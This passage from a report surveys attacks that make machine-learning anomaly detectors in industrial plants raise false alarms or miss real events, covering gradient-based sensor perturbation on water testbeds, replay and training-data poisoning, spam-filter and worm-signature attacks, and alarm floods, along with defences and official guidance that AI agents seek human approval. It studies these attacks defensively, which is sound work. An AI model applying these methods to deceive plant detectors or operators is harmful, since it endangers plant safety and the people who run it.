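But substitution assumes that the sensor is wrong and the model is right. If a cooling fault pushed the reactor's pressure up, the residual would grow as it does during an attack. The detector would correctly raise an alarm, and the controller would then stop using the only reading that showed the fault. Cárdenas and colleagues did not test this case. Their false alarms occurred without a fault, and their attacks involved false readings.

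A trip, by contrast, handles a real fault well but a false reading badly. An owner who cannot tell which one caused an alarm has to decide which mistake would be worse for that process. Substitution for an hour or two seems defensible in a slow reactor with an independent safety system, but it would be reckless in a process that can run away before anyone has looked at the alarm.

Resets fall somewhere between the two, and a reset does not fix a sensor that has failed on its own. Pogorelec suggests a milder use of the same technology, in which a screen shows operators the probability that an intruder has got into each computer. An attacker could still mislead the operators, but could no longer interrupt the process just by changing the traffic.

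### Official guidance on letting AI act

Government agencies have mostly favoured human approval. In their joint principles, CISA and its partners recommend the points of human intervention mentioned earlier and warn that AI alarm errors "could cause unnecessary downtime or safety incidents". They tell owners to compare a system's false positives with the base rate of true ones, a comparison missing from the evaluation of the packet-counting agent. They also say that large language models, the technology behind chatbots, "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

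The principles also recommend that a plant be able to fall back to conventional automation or manual operation when performance crosses a set limit. This protects the plant from a detector that fails on its own. But an attacker who can cause enough false alarms could push the detector past that limit, so that the plant's own procedure switches it off. An owner who adopts such a limit should therefore treat a sudden rise in false alarms as a possible attack and investigate before relying on the fallback for long.

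In May 2026 six agencies from five countries issued further advice, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). It recommends human approval wherever a mistake would have serious consequences, and gives "system resets" as an example. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. An agent that is uncertain should stop and refer the matter to a person. Under that advice, a 30% suspicion would lead to a phone call while the tank kept running.

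The document deals mainly with agents built on large language models in office computing, so it applies to Le and Stadler's agent only by analogy. Its advice to stop when uncertain also needs care in a plant, where stopping the agent is very different from stopping the process. It does recommend STPA and STPA-Sec, which would require an analyst to address this difference by working out when resetting a healthy tank process is dangerous.

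Both documents are only advisory, and the argument against following them is that doing so could make defenders too slow. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert from 30 November, reports that attackers are using AI agents to break into networks faster and on a larger scale. CISA had responded to many such incidents in the United States, some at critical infrastructure organizations. In Le and Stadler's model, an intruder can get from the first scan to a corrupted tank in five steps, or two and a half minutes. If real intrusions moved at that pace, a defender who waited for a manager's approval would often be too late.

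Even so, CISA's alert asks organizations to name authorized users who can carry out "preapproved and tested containment actions", and does not recommend automating the response. Much of the delay in human approval comes from finding the right person and deciding which actions are safe, and a plant can do both in advance.

The time available to respond depends on how long the process takes to become dangerous after tampering, as well as on how fast the intruder moves. In the simulated reactor, the process took at least ten hours to become dangerous, which is ample time for a person to check a pressure gauge. Le and Stadler do not say how long a corrupted tank would take to overflow or run dry, so it is unclear whether their agent needs the power to reset a tank without human approval.

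## Neural-network detectors made to raise false alarms: two water testbeds

The detectors in the simulated reactor used a linear model, and nobody set them off on purpose. In 2021, Jia and colleagues attacked neural networks, which can learn more complicated patterns, using recordings from two small working water systems in Singapore. They wanted both to cause false alarms and to hide real events, and their published results combine the two.

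### The testbeds and the detector

Secure Water Treatment (SWaT) purifies about 19 litres of water a minute in six stages, including ultrafiltration and reverse osmosis. Water Distribution (WADI) lifts water into elevated reservoirs and supplies it to consumer tanks following a preset demand pattern. Jia and colleagues used data from 51 sensors and actuators on SWaT and 121 on WADI.

The SWaT recordings cover seven days of normal operation and four days with 36 staged attacks, such as opening a valve to make a tank overflow. The WADI recordings cover 14 normal days and two days with attacks.

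The detector is a recurrent neural network trained on the normal days. Such a network reads a sequence one step at a time and retains information from earlier steps. On SWaT, it uses the last 12 seconds of data to predict the next value of every sensor and actuator. A CUSUM total for each sensor then adds up the residuals, as in the reactor study. Jia and colleagues chose the thresholds using the same recorded attacks they tested on, so the detector's score on the unaltered data probably overstates its performance.

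### Making normal data look abnormal

The attacker in this study is an insider who can alter data on its way from the sensors to the controllers and knows every detail of the network. Let x be the recent data while the process is normal, δ the change the attacker adds, f(x + δ) the resulting prediction and y the actual next value. To cause a false alarm, the attacker looks for the smallest δ that meets two conditions:

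|f(x + δ) − y| ≥ Δ and |δ| ≤ τ

The first condition requires the prediction error to reach or exceed the threshold Δ. The second keeps the change below a small limit τ. The process must also stay normal, or the alarm would be true.

To find such a change, the attacker calculates the gradient of the prediction error, which shows whether raising or lowering each input would increase the error. The attacker then moves every input a fixed amount in that direction. Changes too small to notice can add up because there are so many. SWaT's 25 sensors supply 300 readings in 12 seconds. If each altered reading moved the prediction by a thousandth of a sensor's range, all 300 together could move it by 30% of the range. To hide a real event, the attacker moves every input the opposite way.

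Jia and colleagues changed the sensor readings by 1% or 10%. In stronger versions of the attack, they also falsified the reported states of valves and pumps, for example from "on" to "off".

### Seven false alarms for every true one

| Data | Precision | Recall | Accuracy | Normal records flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT, unaltered | 0.96 | 0.86 | 89.4% | 5% |
| SWaT, sensors changed by 1% | 0.62 | 0.53 | 52.4% | 49% |
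| SWaT, sensors changed by 10%, plus valves and pumps | 0.12 | 0.84 | 28.8% | 78% |
| WADI, unaltered | 0.62 | 0.70 | 71.4% | 28% |
| WADI, sensors changed by 1% | 0.43 | 0.65 | 52.9% | 55% |
| WADI, sensors changed by 10%, plus valves and pumps | 0.33 | 0.95 | 32.2% | Nearly all |

On SWaT, the largest change cut precision from 0.96 to 0.12. That is about seven false alarms for every true one, compared with one for every 24 true ones before the attack. Each record covers one second, so an alarm that sounds for a minute counts 60 times. Recall fell only from 0.86 to 0.84, so this version of the attack hid almost nothing from the detector and did its damage through false alarms.

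The last column is calculated from the other three, assuming they all describe the same records. For the largest change on SWaT, if 100 records are truly abnormal, the detector catches 84 and misses 16. At a precision of 0.12, the 84 true alarms come with 616 false ones, and adding the 16 misses gives 632 errors. Errors are 71.2% of all records, so there are about 888 records, of which 788 are normal. The detector flags 616 of those 788, or 78%.

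The seven-to-one ratio of false to true alarms is partly due to a fall in the share of records that were truly abnormal. The same calculation puts that share at about 60% in the unaltered data, compared with 11% (100 of 888 records) after the attack. Had it stayed at 60%, the altered data would have produced about 0.6 false alarms per true one. The rise in false alarms from 5% to 78% of normal records is a better measure of the attack's effect on the detector, because it does not depend on how common real events are. In a working plant, where real events occur far less than 11% of the time, the ratio of false to true alarms would be much worse than seven to one.

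WADI's precision fell less, from 0.62 to 0.33 (two false alarms for each true one), but its detector ended up in a worse state. It was in effect stuck on, since about a third of the records were abnormal and an alarm that never stopped would have had about the same precision.

A crew is unlikely to shut down a healthy plant because of an alarm that sounds all day. They would suspect that the detector was faulty and probably disconnect it. An attacker who wanted a shutdown would do better to alter the data for a few minutes at a plausible moment, but Jia and colleagues did not test this.

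### Labels, recordings and a missing crew

To decide which alarms were false, Jia and colleagues labelled SWaT as under attack whenever a reading left the range its operators accept, such as when the level in the first tank read above 1,100 millimetres. They then recalculated these labels from the altered data. If the attack raised a reported level from 1,050 to 1,110 millimetres, an alarm would therefore count as correct even though the tank was fine. The results may omit some induced false alarms for this reason.

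The labels are also hard to reconcile with one another. Jia and colleagues warn that heavy changes can push readings past the accepted limits. That would raise the share of abnormal records, but on SWaT the share fell from 60% to 11%. The starting share of 60% is also odd, because *SRLR* (2025), a paper on recovering a controller's logic as explicit rules, puts the attacked part of SWaT's test data at about 12%.

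A cleaner test would compare the alarms raised by each altered signal with those raised by the original. *IoMT-SecAlarmBench* (2026) does this for connected medical devices. It keeps the clean waveform for every simulated attack and runs both versions through the same alarm monitor, so an alarm that appears only in the altered version must come from the alteration.

Another drawback of recorded data is that the process cannot react. In a live plant, a controller that received a tank level 10% too low might open the inlet valve, and a false alarm could soon become true. An attacker who wanted only the alarm could avoid this by altering just the detector's copy of the data. Jia and colleagues expect their results to hold on the network between controllers too.

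The researchers did not stop a plant, and they left open whether a less accurate detector could lead to a breakdown. The experiment shows that an insider can make these detectors raise false alarms, but no operators took part, so it did not test how a crew would respond.

### Rule checkers

Many plants also have rule checkers, which raise an alarm when readings break a known relationship between sensors and actuators. SWaT has 23 such rules, one of which requires the inlet valve to be open 12 seconds after the level in the first tank is 500 millimetres or lower. These rules caught 88% of the data with the largest changes, and accuracy rose back to 86%. A further search for combinations of valve and pump states got past the rules and brought accuracy down again, to 40%.

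The protection was uneven even before that search. A single rule, linking a chemical reading to two pumps, accounted for 71% of the detected cases, and seven rules caught nothing. The rules depend mainly on the states of valves and pumps, and Jia and colleagues note that small changes to sensor readings do not affect them. The attack that changed only the sensor readings, by 1%, would therefore probably have passed the rules. That attack made the detector flag about half of SWaT's normal records.

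Rule checkers have a more basic problem when the attacker wants an alarm, because a checker that catches falsified data raises an alarm too, while the process is still running normally. That alarm is a failure for an attacker trying to hide, but it may be as useful as fooling the neural network for one trying to disturb the crew. The rules do help if the plant treats a broken rule as a sign of bad data, since a physically impossible combination of readings is a reason to look for a faulty instrument or an intruder before anyone trips the process.

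Jia and colleagues also trained classifiers to recognize altered data, and these were nearly perfect on changes like those in their training data. On SWaT, however, classifiers trained on 10% changes to the sensors missed nearly all 1% changes. Training on the smallest changes worked better, but a defender has to know roughly what the attacker will do.

### When a failed attempt to hide causes alarms

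An attacker can cause an alarm without knowing the detector or intending to set it off. In a replay attack, the intruder records normal readings and plays them back to cover up tampering. Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2020), in *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*, tested replay attacks on WADI and on a simulated water network with 43 sensors. Their main detector was an autoencoder, a neural network trained to reproduce normal readings. It raises an alarm when it reproduces the current readings badly.

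The table gives the share of attacked records that the detector flagged:

| Sensors replayed | Simulated network | WADI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Some | 0.94 (25 of 43) | 0.89 (30 of 82) |
| Most | 0.17 (40 of 43) | 0.55 (70 of 82) |
| All | 0 | 0.07 |

Replaying old readings from every sensor hid the tampering almost completely, but replaying only some sensors made it easier to detect because the old readings no longer agreed with the live ones. For example, yesterday's flow reading may show that a pump is off while today's pressure reading shows that it is on. Two other kinds of neural network reacted the same way on the simulated water network, where replaying 20 of the 43 sensors raised their recall from 0.63 to 0.90 and from 0.67 to 0.96.

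The choice of sensors matters as well as the number. When the attacker replayed readings from just the sensors attached to one controller, recall fell to 0.36 on the simulated network but dropped only slightly, to 0.64, on WADI.

Erba and colleagues counted these extra alarms only while someone was tampering with the process, so they were not false alarms. Still, the mismatch between old and live readings should also occur in a plant that is running normally. If it does, an intruder could set off this kind of detector with only a recording and access to some of the sensors, far less than Jia's insider needs.

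Ghafouri, Vorobeychik and Koutsoukos (2018) pointed out in *Adversarial Regression for Detecting Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems* that when a detector predicts each sensor's reading from the others, slightly changing one reading can make a different sensor look anomalous. They regarded this as an obstacle for an attacker trying to stay hidden, but someone who wants to cause alarms could use it to direct the crew to an instrument that is working correctly.

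### Newer attacks and defences

*Budgeted Indirect Adversarial Attack on Graph-Based Anomaly Detection in Sensor Networks* (Xaviar and Ardakanian, 2025) describes an attack on graph neural networks. These detectors learn which sensors are related and predict each sensor's reading partly from its neighbours. The attacker cannot alter the target sensor and can alter only a few others. The attacker knows how the sensors are linked but has only partial knowledge of the model. In one SWaT example, small changes to a flow meter and a chemical analyser caused false alarms about the level in a tank and also hid real anomalies there.

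Across three datasets, including SWaT and WADI, the attack reduced the detectors' F1-score, which combines precision and recall, by 36 to 50% on average. Like Jia's accuracy figures, this score counts false alarms and missed events together. The attack also weakens a defence discussed earlier, securing the most important sensor. That helps little if the detector checks the sensor's readings against nearby sensors that an attacker can alter, and a technician who inspects the tank gauge will find nothing wrong with it.

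Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026), in *ConfGuard*, measured false alarms separately. Using simulated aircraft engines, they attacked a neural network that estimates how many more operating cycles a machine will last. A software agent built on a large language model uses this estimate to order maintenance. One fixed pattern of small sensor changes made 70% of the readings from healthy engines look as if they came from engines needing immediate maintenance. The attacker could typically shorten the estimate by 67 cycles but lengthen it by only nine.

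Their defence relies on a physical fact: a machine's remaining life cannot rise, and it falls by no more than one cycle per cycle of use. If a new estimate departs too far from the machine's recent history, the system refers the decision to a person. They compared this check with a statistical detector that looks for unusual readings:

| Attacker | Healthy readings turned into false alarms, statistical detector | Healthy readings turned into false alarms, physical check |
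|---|---|---|
| Uses the fixed pattern | 0% | 0.6% |
| Knows the threshold and stays under it | 50% | 4.6% |
| Knows the threshold and pushes a little further each time | Not tested | 64% |

The persistent attacker succeeds because each false estimate that passes the check is added to the history used to judge the next one. Resetting that history only at inspections, held every 25 cycles, reduced the 64% figure to 48%. With inspections every 50 cycles, the history was too old to be useful and the figure was 66%.

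An attacker can also exploit the check itself. Arunkumar and colleagues deliberately made estimates look implausible, which forced the system to refer 96% of its decisions to people. None of those decisions was wrong, but staff would have had to do the agent's work. The researchers had no defence against this, although they point out that so many referrals would at least alert the plant to an attack.

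*Fortifying Time Series* (Liu, Alpcan and colleagues, 2026) describes another defence, which offers a mathematical guarantee. The method adds random noise to many copies of the input, scores each copy and uses a percentile of the scores. It then calculates how far that percentile could move if an attacker altered the input by less than a set limit. If the percentile cannot cross the threshold, then with 99.9% confidence no change below that limit can cause a false alarm or hide an anomaly. The measure of change allows for readings that are only shifted or stretched in time. The guarantee does not cover larger changes, and it gives little protection to normal readings that score close to the threshold. The method was tested on several public datasets, but not on SWaT or WADI.

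Liu and colleagues list two aims for an attacker, hiding an anomaly and causing a false alarm. Other recent work still focuses mostly on missed attacks, including *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026), which covers poisoning. The clearest statement of the false-alarm aim is in *RedHerring Attack* (Rusert, 2025), which concerns software that screens text. Rusert altered news texts and film reviews so that a tampering detector raised an alarm while the main classifier still gave the right answer. The purpose was to make moderators distrust the detector. Its accuracy fell by 20 to 71 percentage points on average, depending on the detector and dataset. The equivalent in a plant would be an alarm that sounds while every other instrument reads normal.

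Ordinary false alarms remain common even with newer detectors. *ASTRO* (2026) reports about 20,000 false positives in 496,800 seconds of normal SWaT data, or 4% of the time. Erba and colleagues ran their detector on the live WADI system for seven hours of normal operation, and it raised two ten-minute false alarms, or 5% of the time.

### Are missed attacks worse?

Jia and colleagues consider missed attacks the more serious danger in industrial plants, which is reasonable for their testbeds. If the detector only alerts an operator, a false alarm wastes some time, while an undetected attack may burst a pipe or run a pump dry. Arunkumar and colleagues make a similar comparison in dollars. In their model, an unnecessary maintenance job costs $200 and a missed failure costs $50,000, so one missed failure costs as much as 250 unnecessary jobs.

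That ratio depends on what happens after the alarm. If the alarm shuts down the plant, a false one loses at least a day's production. Replacement power for the Hatch reactor cost about $1 million a day, which would equal the cost of 20 of those missed failures. Where a sudden stop is dangerous, a false alarm can injure people, just as a missed attack can.

The view also depends on the learned detector being the last line of defence. In a plant with a separate safety instrumented system, that system may still stop the process if the detector misses an attack and the pressure climbs too high. The safety system offers no similar protection against a needless trip. When a plant's other protections are better, a missed attack does less harm, so a false alarm matters more by comparison.

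The two errors are also linked. *Information-Theoretic Digital Twins for Stealthy Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2026) describes missed detections as dangerous and notes that too many false alarms cause alarm fatigue, but alarm fatigue also leads to missed detections. An attacker who finds it hard to hide from a detector may therefore get the same result by making it so unreliable that operators stop using it. The engines are an example of where hiding is harder, since their estimates were much easier to move towards failure.

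## Detectors driven out of use: the spam filter and worm filter experiments

Computer-security researchers studied ways to make protective systems harm their owners well before anyone applied the idea to industrial plants. Two early experiments targeted a system for blocking computer worms (2006) and an email spam filter (2008). Both systems are now obsolete, but they learned from recent data that outsiders could influence, as some plant detectors do.

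### Teaching a spam filter to distrust ordinary words

Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008), in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, attacked SpamBayes, a filter that learns from messages already sorted into spam and legitimate mail. It gives each word a score between 0 and 1:

score = share of spam containing the word ÷ (share of spam containing it + share of legitimate mail containing it)

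The filter then combines the scores of up to 150 of the most informative words into a score for the whole message. By default, it labels a message as spam if the score is above 0.9, legitimate if it is 0.15 or below, and "unsure" if it is in between.

The attacker sends the victim emails that contain a whole dictionary. These really are unwanted, so the filter learns from them as spam, and ordinary words start to look suspicious. Suppose the training set has 5,000 spam messages and 5,000 legitimate ones, and the word "turbine" appears in five legitimate messages and no spam. Its score is 0. After 101 dictionary emails, the word appears in 2% of spam and 0.1% of legitimate mail, so its score jumps to about 0.95. A common word suffers less. If "meeting" appeared in 500 legitimate messages and 50 spam messages, its score would rise only from 0.09 to 0.23. (SpamBayes also pulls the scores of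 rarely seen words towards a neutral value, which this example leaves out.)

Nelson and colleagues tested this attack on 10,000 emails, half of them spam. Their most effective practical word list held 90,000 words from Usenet, an early network of discussion forums, and so included slang and common misspellings. When 101 attack emails made up 1% of the training messages, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail.

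The 1% figure understates the attack's size because each attack email was very long. When attack emails made up 2% of the messages, they contained 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail, so at 1% they would have contained about three times as many.

The researchers argued that a victim losing this much mail would either disable the filter or keep searching the spam folder, and would see the attacker's advertisements either way. This is plausible, but they did not test it with users.

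They also tried a narrower attack that blocks one expected message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. The attacker guesses some of the words in that message and sends spam containing them. With 300 attack emails, an initial inbox of 5,000 and 30% of the words guessed correctly, the filter changed its classification of 60% of the target messages. The victim might never notice, because the filter would still handle other mail normally. A similar attack on a plant detector might cause false trips only during start-ups, when they could do the most harm.

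### Two defences for the filter

One defence measured how each new email affected the filter's accuracy before adding it to the training set. Nelson and colleagues trained small filters with and without the email and compared their errors on 50 other messages. Every dictionary email reduced the number of legitimate messages classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, while ordinary spam reduced it by at most 4.4. A cutoff between these values caught all the attack emails and rejected none of the 120 ordinary spam messages in the test. The defence failed against the narrower attack, whose damage appears only when the target message arrives.

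Their other defence recalculated the filter's two thresholds from the data. The filter no longer classified legitimate mail as spam, although it marked a moderate amount as "unsure". But it also marked almost all the real spam as "unsure", even when attack emails made up only 1% of the training set. The new thresholds removed the false alarms but also most of the filter's usefulness. A plant that raises its detector's threshold to stop induced alarms risks the same result.

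### The allergy attack

A worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer. Some worms spread too fast for people to respond, so researchers built systems that collected suspicious network traffic and looked for recurring strings of bytes. The systems used these strings as signatures, and the network blocked any traffic that matched one.

*Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation* (Chung and Mok, 2006) showed how an attacker could make an automatic signature generator produce signatures that match normal traffic. The network then blocks legitimate visitors. Unlike the spam attack, this one does not depend on anyone losing patience with the detector, so it is closer to an induced trip than to a detector falling out of use.

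Chung and Mok tested the attack on Autograph, a system that flagged any computer that made many failed attempts to connect to others. Their two attacking machines first made enough failed attempts to be flagged, then sent fragments of an ordinary request for a web page. Autograph treated the fragments as parts of a worm and turned them into signatures. The attack succeeded in at least eight of ten rounds at every setting where the fragments were long enough for Autograph to use. One signature was enough to block the page, and many of the signatures would have blocked every web request from Internet Explorer, then a leading browser.

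As a safeguard, Autograph kept a list of normal byte strings that it must never use as signatures. Chung and Mok filled the list with strings from the target pages and five related pages, but it did not block fragments that straddled two listed strings. They ran the test on recorded traffic from their own machines, without the background noise of a real network, and analysed eight other systems without testing them.

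Chung and Mok also described a delayed version of the attack. Web addresses often contain dates, so an attacker could cause the system to generate a signature that matches next month's pages. The signature would match nothing in current traffic, so it would pass any check against that traffic, then start blocking visitors when the pages appeared. A follow-up paper (Chung and Mok, 2007) presented two more attacks that such checks could not stop if normal traffic had certain common characteristics.

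Chung and Mok attributed the weakness to generating signatures without checking what part the bytes played in an attack. Systems that required evidence of an actual attempt to take over a computer were harder to mislead, though not immune. A plant can apply the same principle by requiring evidence that a reading is physically dangerous, as well as unusual, before stopping the process.

### How a plant detector could learn the wrong normal

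Some plant detectors also retrain regularly, because equipment wears and operating conditions change. *Adaptive Anomaly Detection for Identifying Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Moriano, Hespeler and colleagues, 2024) reviews 65 papers on detectors that adapt to such changes. One common method, the sliding window, trains the detector on only the most recent data. A short window gives an attacker more influence. To supply 1% of the training data, an attacker would have to falsify readings for more than three and a half days if the window covered a year, but for only about 100 minutes if it covered a week.

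The dictionary attack does not transfer directly to many plant detectors. SpamBayes learned from examples of bad mail, which anyone could send, whereas these detectors learn only from normal operation. An attacker therefore cannot get healthy readings labeled as bad, but could shift what the detector learns as normal and then stop, so that healthy readings set off alarms.

A simple illustration has a reactor at a constant, healthy temperature and a detector with a threshold of five degrees. The detector retrains every week on the previous week's readings:

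| Week | Degrees the attacker adds to the reading | Detector's prediction, compared with the true temperature | Residual | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | Correct | 3 | No |
| 2 | 6 | 3 too high | 3 | No |
| 3 | 0 | 6 too high | 6 | Yes, at every reading |

By the third week the attacker has left, every reading is accurate and the alarm never stops.

A common precaution, retraining only on readings that did not raise an alarm, would make this worse. It is meant to keep attacks out of the training data, but in week three it would discard every accurate reading, so the detector could not recover by itself. Retraining on all the readings would fix the detector within a week, but would also let an attacker train it to treat a dangerous temperature as normal.

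The illustration assumes that the false readings reach only the detector, so the controller does not react to them. A detector that compared the temperature with pressure and flow might also detect the mismatch in the first week.

As with the defence that tested each email, operators could test the retrained detector on trusted old recordings before putting it into service. This test would catch the detector in this example, which would raise alarms on almost any healthy recording. It could miss a detector that raises false alarms only in a condition absent from the recordings, such as an unusually hot summer, much as a check against today's web traffic misses a signature that matches only next month's pages.

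### Poisoning studies on industrial detectors

The main experiments on poisoning industrial detectors aimed to make a detector miss a planned attack, not to cause false alarms. In *Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020), the attacker falsifies sensor readings little by little so that an autoencoder retrained on them comes to accept the readings planned for the attack.

Using recordings from the SWaT water testbed, the researchers found suitable readings for only four of ten attacks, and only after weakening the attacks. Adding two related sensors to the model protected it against three of the four, and halving the threshold protected it against the fourth.

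One obstacle to the attack was that stronger poisoning set off alarms, either on the falsified readings or on clean data. An attacker trying to discredit the detector wants alarms on clean data, so this result does not show that the detector is equally hard to drive into false alarms.

Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2021), in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, had more success at hiding attacks. They simulated seven attacks on SWaT data and hid each one in at least one setting, sometimes with a single poisoning sample. Their method sometimes "over-poisoned" the detector, which then raised alarms on clean data, so the program added normal data until the alarms stopped. An attacker who wanted false alarms could skip this step. They do not report the number of alarms, so their results suggest that such an attack is possible but do not show how disruptive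 it would be.

Lowering the threshold made poisoning harder, and on SWaT the threshold could drop from 0.2 to 0.05 without causing false alarms. A plant that raises its threshold after nuisance alarms therefore makes poisoning easier. An attacker might first cause false alarms, wait for the owner to raise the threshold, and then poison the detector to hide a real attack. Neither study tested this combination.

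The same researchers and Luca Demetrio added a simulation of the Tennessee Eastman plant in *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors* (2022), and stressed how hard it is to poison a process whose controls keep reacting.

In 2026, *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* compared 11 detectors on SWaT after mixing recorded attacks into their supposedly normal training data. Adding 1% attack data cut the F1-score of one detector, which compares the angles between data points, from 0.87 to about 0.31. Principal component analysis, a much simpler statistical method, never lost more than 0.045 from its F1-score, even at 10%. The study reports separate results for missed attacks but not for false alarms, although it notes that some contaminated detectors may have missed fewer attacks only because they raised more false alarms.

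### How a plant weakens its own detector

An owner tired of nuisance alarms has several options short of removing the detector. In control systems, for example, staff can suppress the alarms for a single tag, which is a named data point such as one sensor's reading.

| Response | What the plant loses | What an attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the threshold | Alarms for small departures, and some of the warning time for large ones | Room to push the process further before an alarm |
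| Suppress a tag | Alarms about one reading | A blind spot, perhaps one the attacker chose |
| Bypass the trip | Automatic shutdown by the detector | Time while an operator decides what to do |
| Remove the detector | All its warnings | Freedom from having to evade it |

Any of these changes may be sensible at the time, as bypassing the trip was in the earlier example, which used invented accident figures. The danger is that nobody reverses the change when the alarms stop.

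*The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and U, 2026) measured how often that happens in office security, using nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of rules for spotting intruders in computer logs. When a rule raises too many false alarms, its maintainers add an exclusion, which makes the rule ignore a particular circumstance. One rule raises an alarm when someone deletes or disables important scheduled tasks in Windows. Upgrades to Microsoft's antivirus software kept setting it off, so a maintainer made it ignore any deletion or disabling by a machine account.

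Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times. An estimated 87% were still in force three years later, and they lasted just as long when the rule they applied to was the only one in the collection that covered a particular attack technique. Removing an exclusion takes more effort than adding one, because someone has to find out why it is there and whether anything still depends on it.

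An attacker could match 64% of the exclusions that name a file or its location just by choosing the right filename. An attacker who could cause the original false alarms might also influence which exclusion the defenders write, then use it to avoid detection. This is an inference, since Dhananjeyan and U did not investigate why each false alarm occurred. The rules they studied are also public and cover office computers, so a plant's exclusions may differ.

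People disable warnings of physical danger for the same reason. In 1997 a Korean Air jet hit a hill near Guam's airport, killing 228 people. The US Federal Aviation Administration had switched off a low-altitude warning system across most of the area because it produced nuisance warnings. US investigators mainly blamed the crew's handling of the approach but named the disabled system as a contributing factor.

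The Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in 2010, killing 11 people. Its chief electronics technician, Mike Williams, later testified that the general alarm had been set not to sound automatically because managers did not want false alarms waking people at night. The rig's owner, Transocean, replied that the setting was intentional and followed accepted maritime practice. Neither case involved an attacker or a machine-learning detector, and the reason for the rig's setting remains disputed.

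Rules limit such changes where safety depends on the equipment. The process-safety standard IEC 61511 allows a plant to keep running with a safety function bypassed only if other measures control the risk. US nuclear licences limit how long a reactor can operate with required protection channels out of service. The alarm-management standard ISA-18.2 lets operators temporarily silence (or "shelve") a nuisance alarm but requires a formal review for permanent changes.

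These rules may not cover a learned detector if the plant treats it as an optional monitoring tool. Its owner can still borrow from them by recording why each suppression or bypass exists, who is responsible for it and when it expires.

Ranking alarms is a less drastic alternative. *From Benchmarks to Production* (2026) describes a monitoring system for electricity production whose users had struggled mainly with the number of alarms. Ranking them significantly reduced alert fatigue and let staff start with the most important alarms without switching off the rest. But most of the remaining false alarms came from events unlike the training data, so an attacker who can create unusual but harmless readings might be able to push a false alarm to the top of the list.

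## Alarm floods against human operators: the Milford Haven refinery and a model of feint attacks

An alarm flood is a burst of alarms that arrive too fast for an operator to handle. Even a crew that trusts its alarms can miss an important one if hundreds arrive at once. Floods usually begin with a real upset, but an attacker could also cause one by triggering false alarms, either to hide a real event or to keep the crew too busy to run the plant.

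### The Milford Haven explosion

On the morning of 24 July 1994, a lightning storm disturbed Texaco's refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, and started a fire. Staff shut down several units but kept running the catalytic cracker, which breaks heavy oil into petrol and other light products. A few hours later, about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped from the flare system and exploded. The explosion injured 26 people, none of them seriously, and caused about £48 million of damage.

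A valve that should have let liquid out of part of the cracker was shut, although the control system showed it as open. As at Texas City, liquid kept flowing in but could not drain normally. The excess passed through relief valves into the flare system and filled a drum meant to catch small amounts of liquid. From there it entered a corroded pipe, which broke.

The official investigation found that the two operators received 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes, or one every 2.4 seconds. If they had shared the alarms equally, each would have had less than five seconds to read an alarm, work out its cause and respond. They missed the alarm for a high liquid level in the flare drum, which would have shown them where the liquid was going.

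The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, lists the causes in *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*. The operators responded less effectively because there were so many alarms, and their screens gave no overview of the process. The crew also tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down.

Many of these alarms were presumably true, since the plant was in trouble. False alarms would take just as long to read, but a crew might recognize an induced flood sooner if every other instrument showed a steady process. An induced flood would also need a different response. Shutting down early would probably have prevented the Milford Haven explosion, but if a crew shut down whenever it lost track of its alarms, an attacker could use false alarms to stop a plant that was running normally.

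The investigators recommended that a plant's safety not ultimately depend on an operator's response to an alarm. A separate safety instrumented system meets that recommendation without requiring the crew to stop the plant at every alarm flood.

### How many alarms an operator can handle

Two documents now guide most alarm systems in process plants: EEMUA 191, from a British association of equipment users, and the US standard ISA-18.2. *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), from the IChemE Safety Centre, an industry group within the Institution of Chemical Engineers, summarizes their targets. An operator's console should produce about one alarm every ten minutes on average, on the assumption that an operator needs that long to assess the situation, correct it and see the reading begin to recover.

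A flood begins when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. An alarm system should be in flood less than 1% of the time. At Milford Haven, the final rate was equivalent to 250 alarms in ten minutes, shared between two people.

Many plants have been far from these targets. The Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011) compares EEMUA's recommendations with typical rates in several industries:

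| | Average alarms a day | Peak alarms in ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
| EEMUA recommendation | 144 | 10 |
| Oil and gas | 1,200 | 220 |
| Petrochemicals | 1,500 | 180 |
| Power | 2,000 | 350 |
| Other industries | 900 | 180 |

These figures are at least 15 years old, and many companies have since cleaned up their alarm systems. But an operator who gets 2,000 alarms a day already receives one every 43 seconds on average, so an attacker would not need to add many.

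Both guides also recommend sorting alarms by priority, with about 80% low, 15% medium and 5% high. That helps only if the priorities are right. At Milford Haven there were too many alarms and they were poorly prioritized, so the operators could not use the priorities to find the flare drum alarm.

### Six checks an hour

Tools for deliberately causing alarm floods have existed for at least 25 years. Patton, Yurcik and Doss (2001), in *An Achilles’ Heel in Signature-Based IDS*, tested one against Snort, a program that compares network traffic with a list of known attack patterns. Their tool could imitate nearly every pattern on the list. They also described Stick, a separate tool that produced 450 imitations within two seconds. They showed that an attacker could make Snort raise false alerts, but did not test how people would respond.

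An alarm flood makes an operator less likely to find a real event. Suppose an operator needs ten minutes to check each alarm, and 60 alarms arrive in an hour: one real, nine ordinary false alarms and 50 that an attacker has induced. The operator can check only six that hour, so if they pick at random, the chance of checking the real one is 6 ÷ 60, or 10%. Without the attack, there would have been ten alarms and the chance would have been 60%.

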